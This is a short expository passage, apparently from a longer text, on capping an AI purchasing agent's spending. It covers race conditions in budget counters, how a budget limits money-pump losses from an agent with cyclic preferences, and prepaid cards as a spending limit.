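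The counter has to reserve money before it approves a purchase. Suppose a user has set a budget of $200 and $185 has been spent. Two copies of the agent each request $15 at the same moment. If the program checks both requests before recording either, it will approve both, and the total will reach $215.

A budget limits the damage from a money pump without preventing it. The agent with cyclic preferences can make 200 swaps at $1 each before a $200 budget stops it. After that, it can't buy anything useful either. If the budget renews every month, the dealer can take up to $2,400 a year.

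A prepaid card can replace the counter. If the card starts with $200 and can't be overdrawn, its balance tracks the agent's total spending, so the agent needs no other record. This protection disappears if the user sets the card to refill automatically when the balance runs low.
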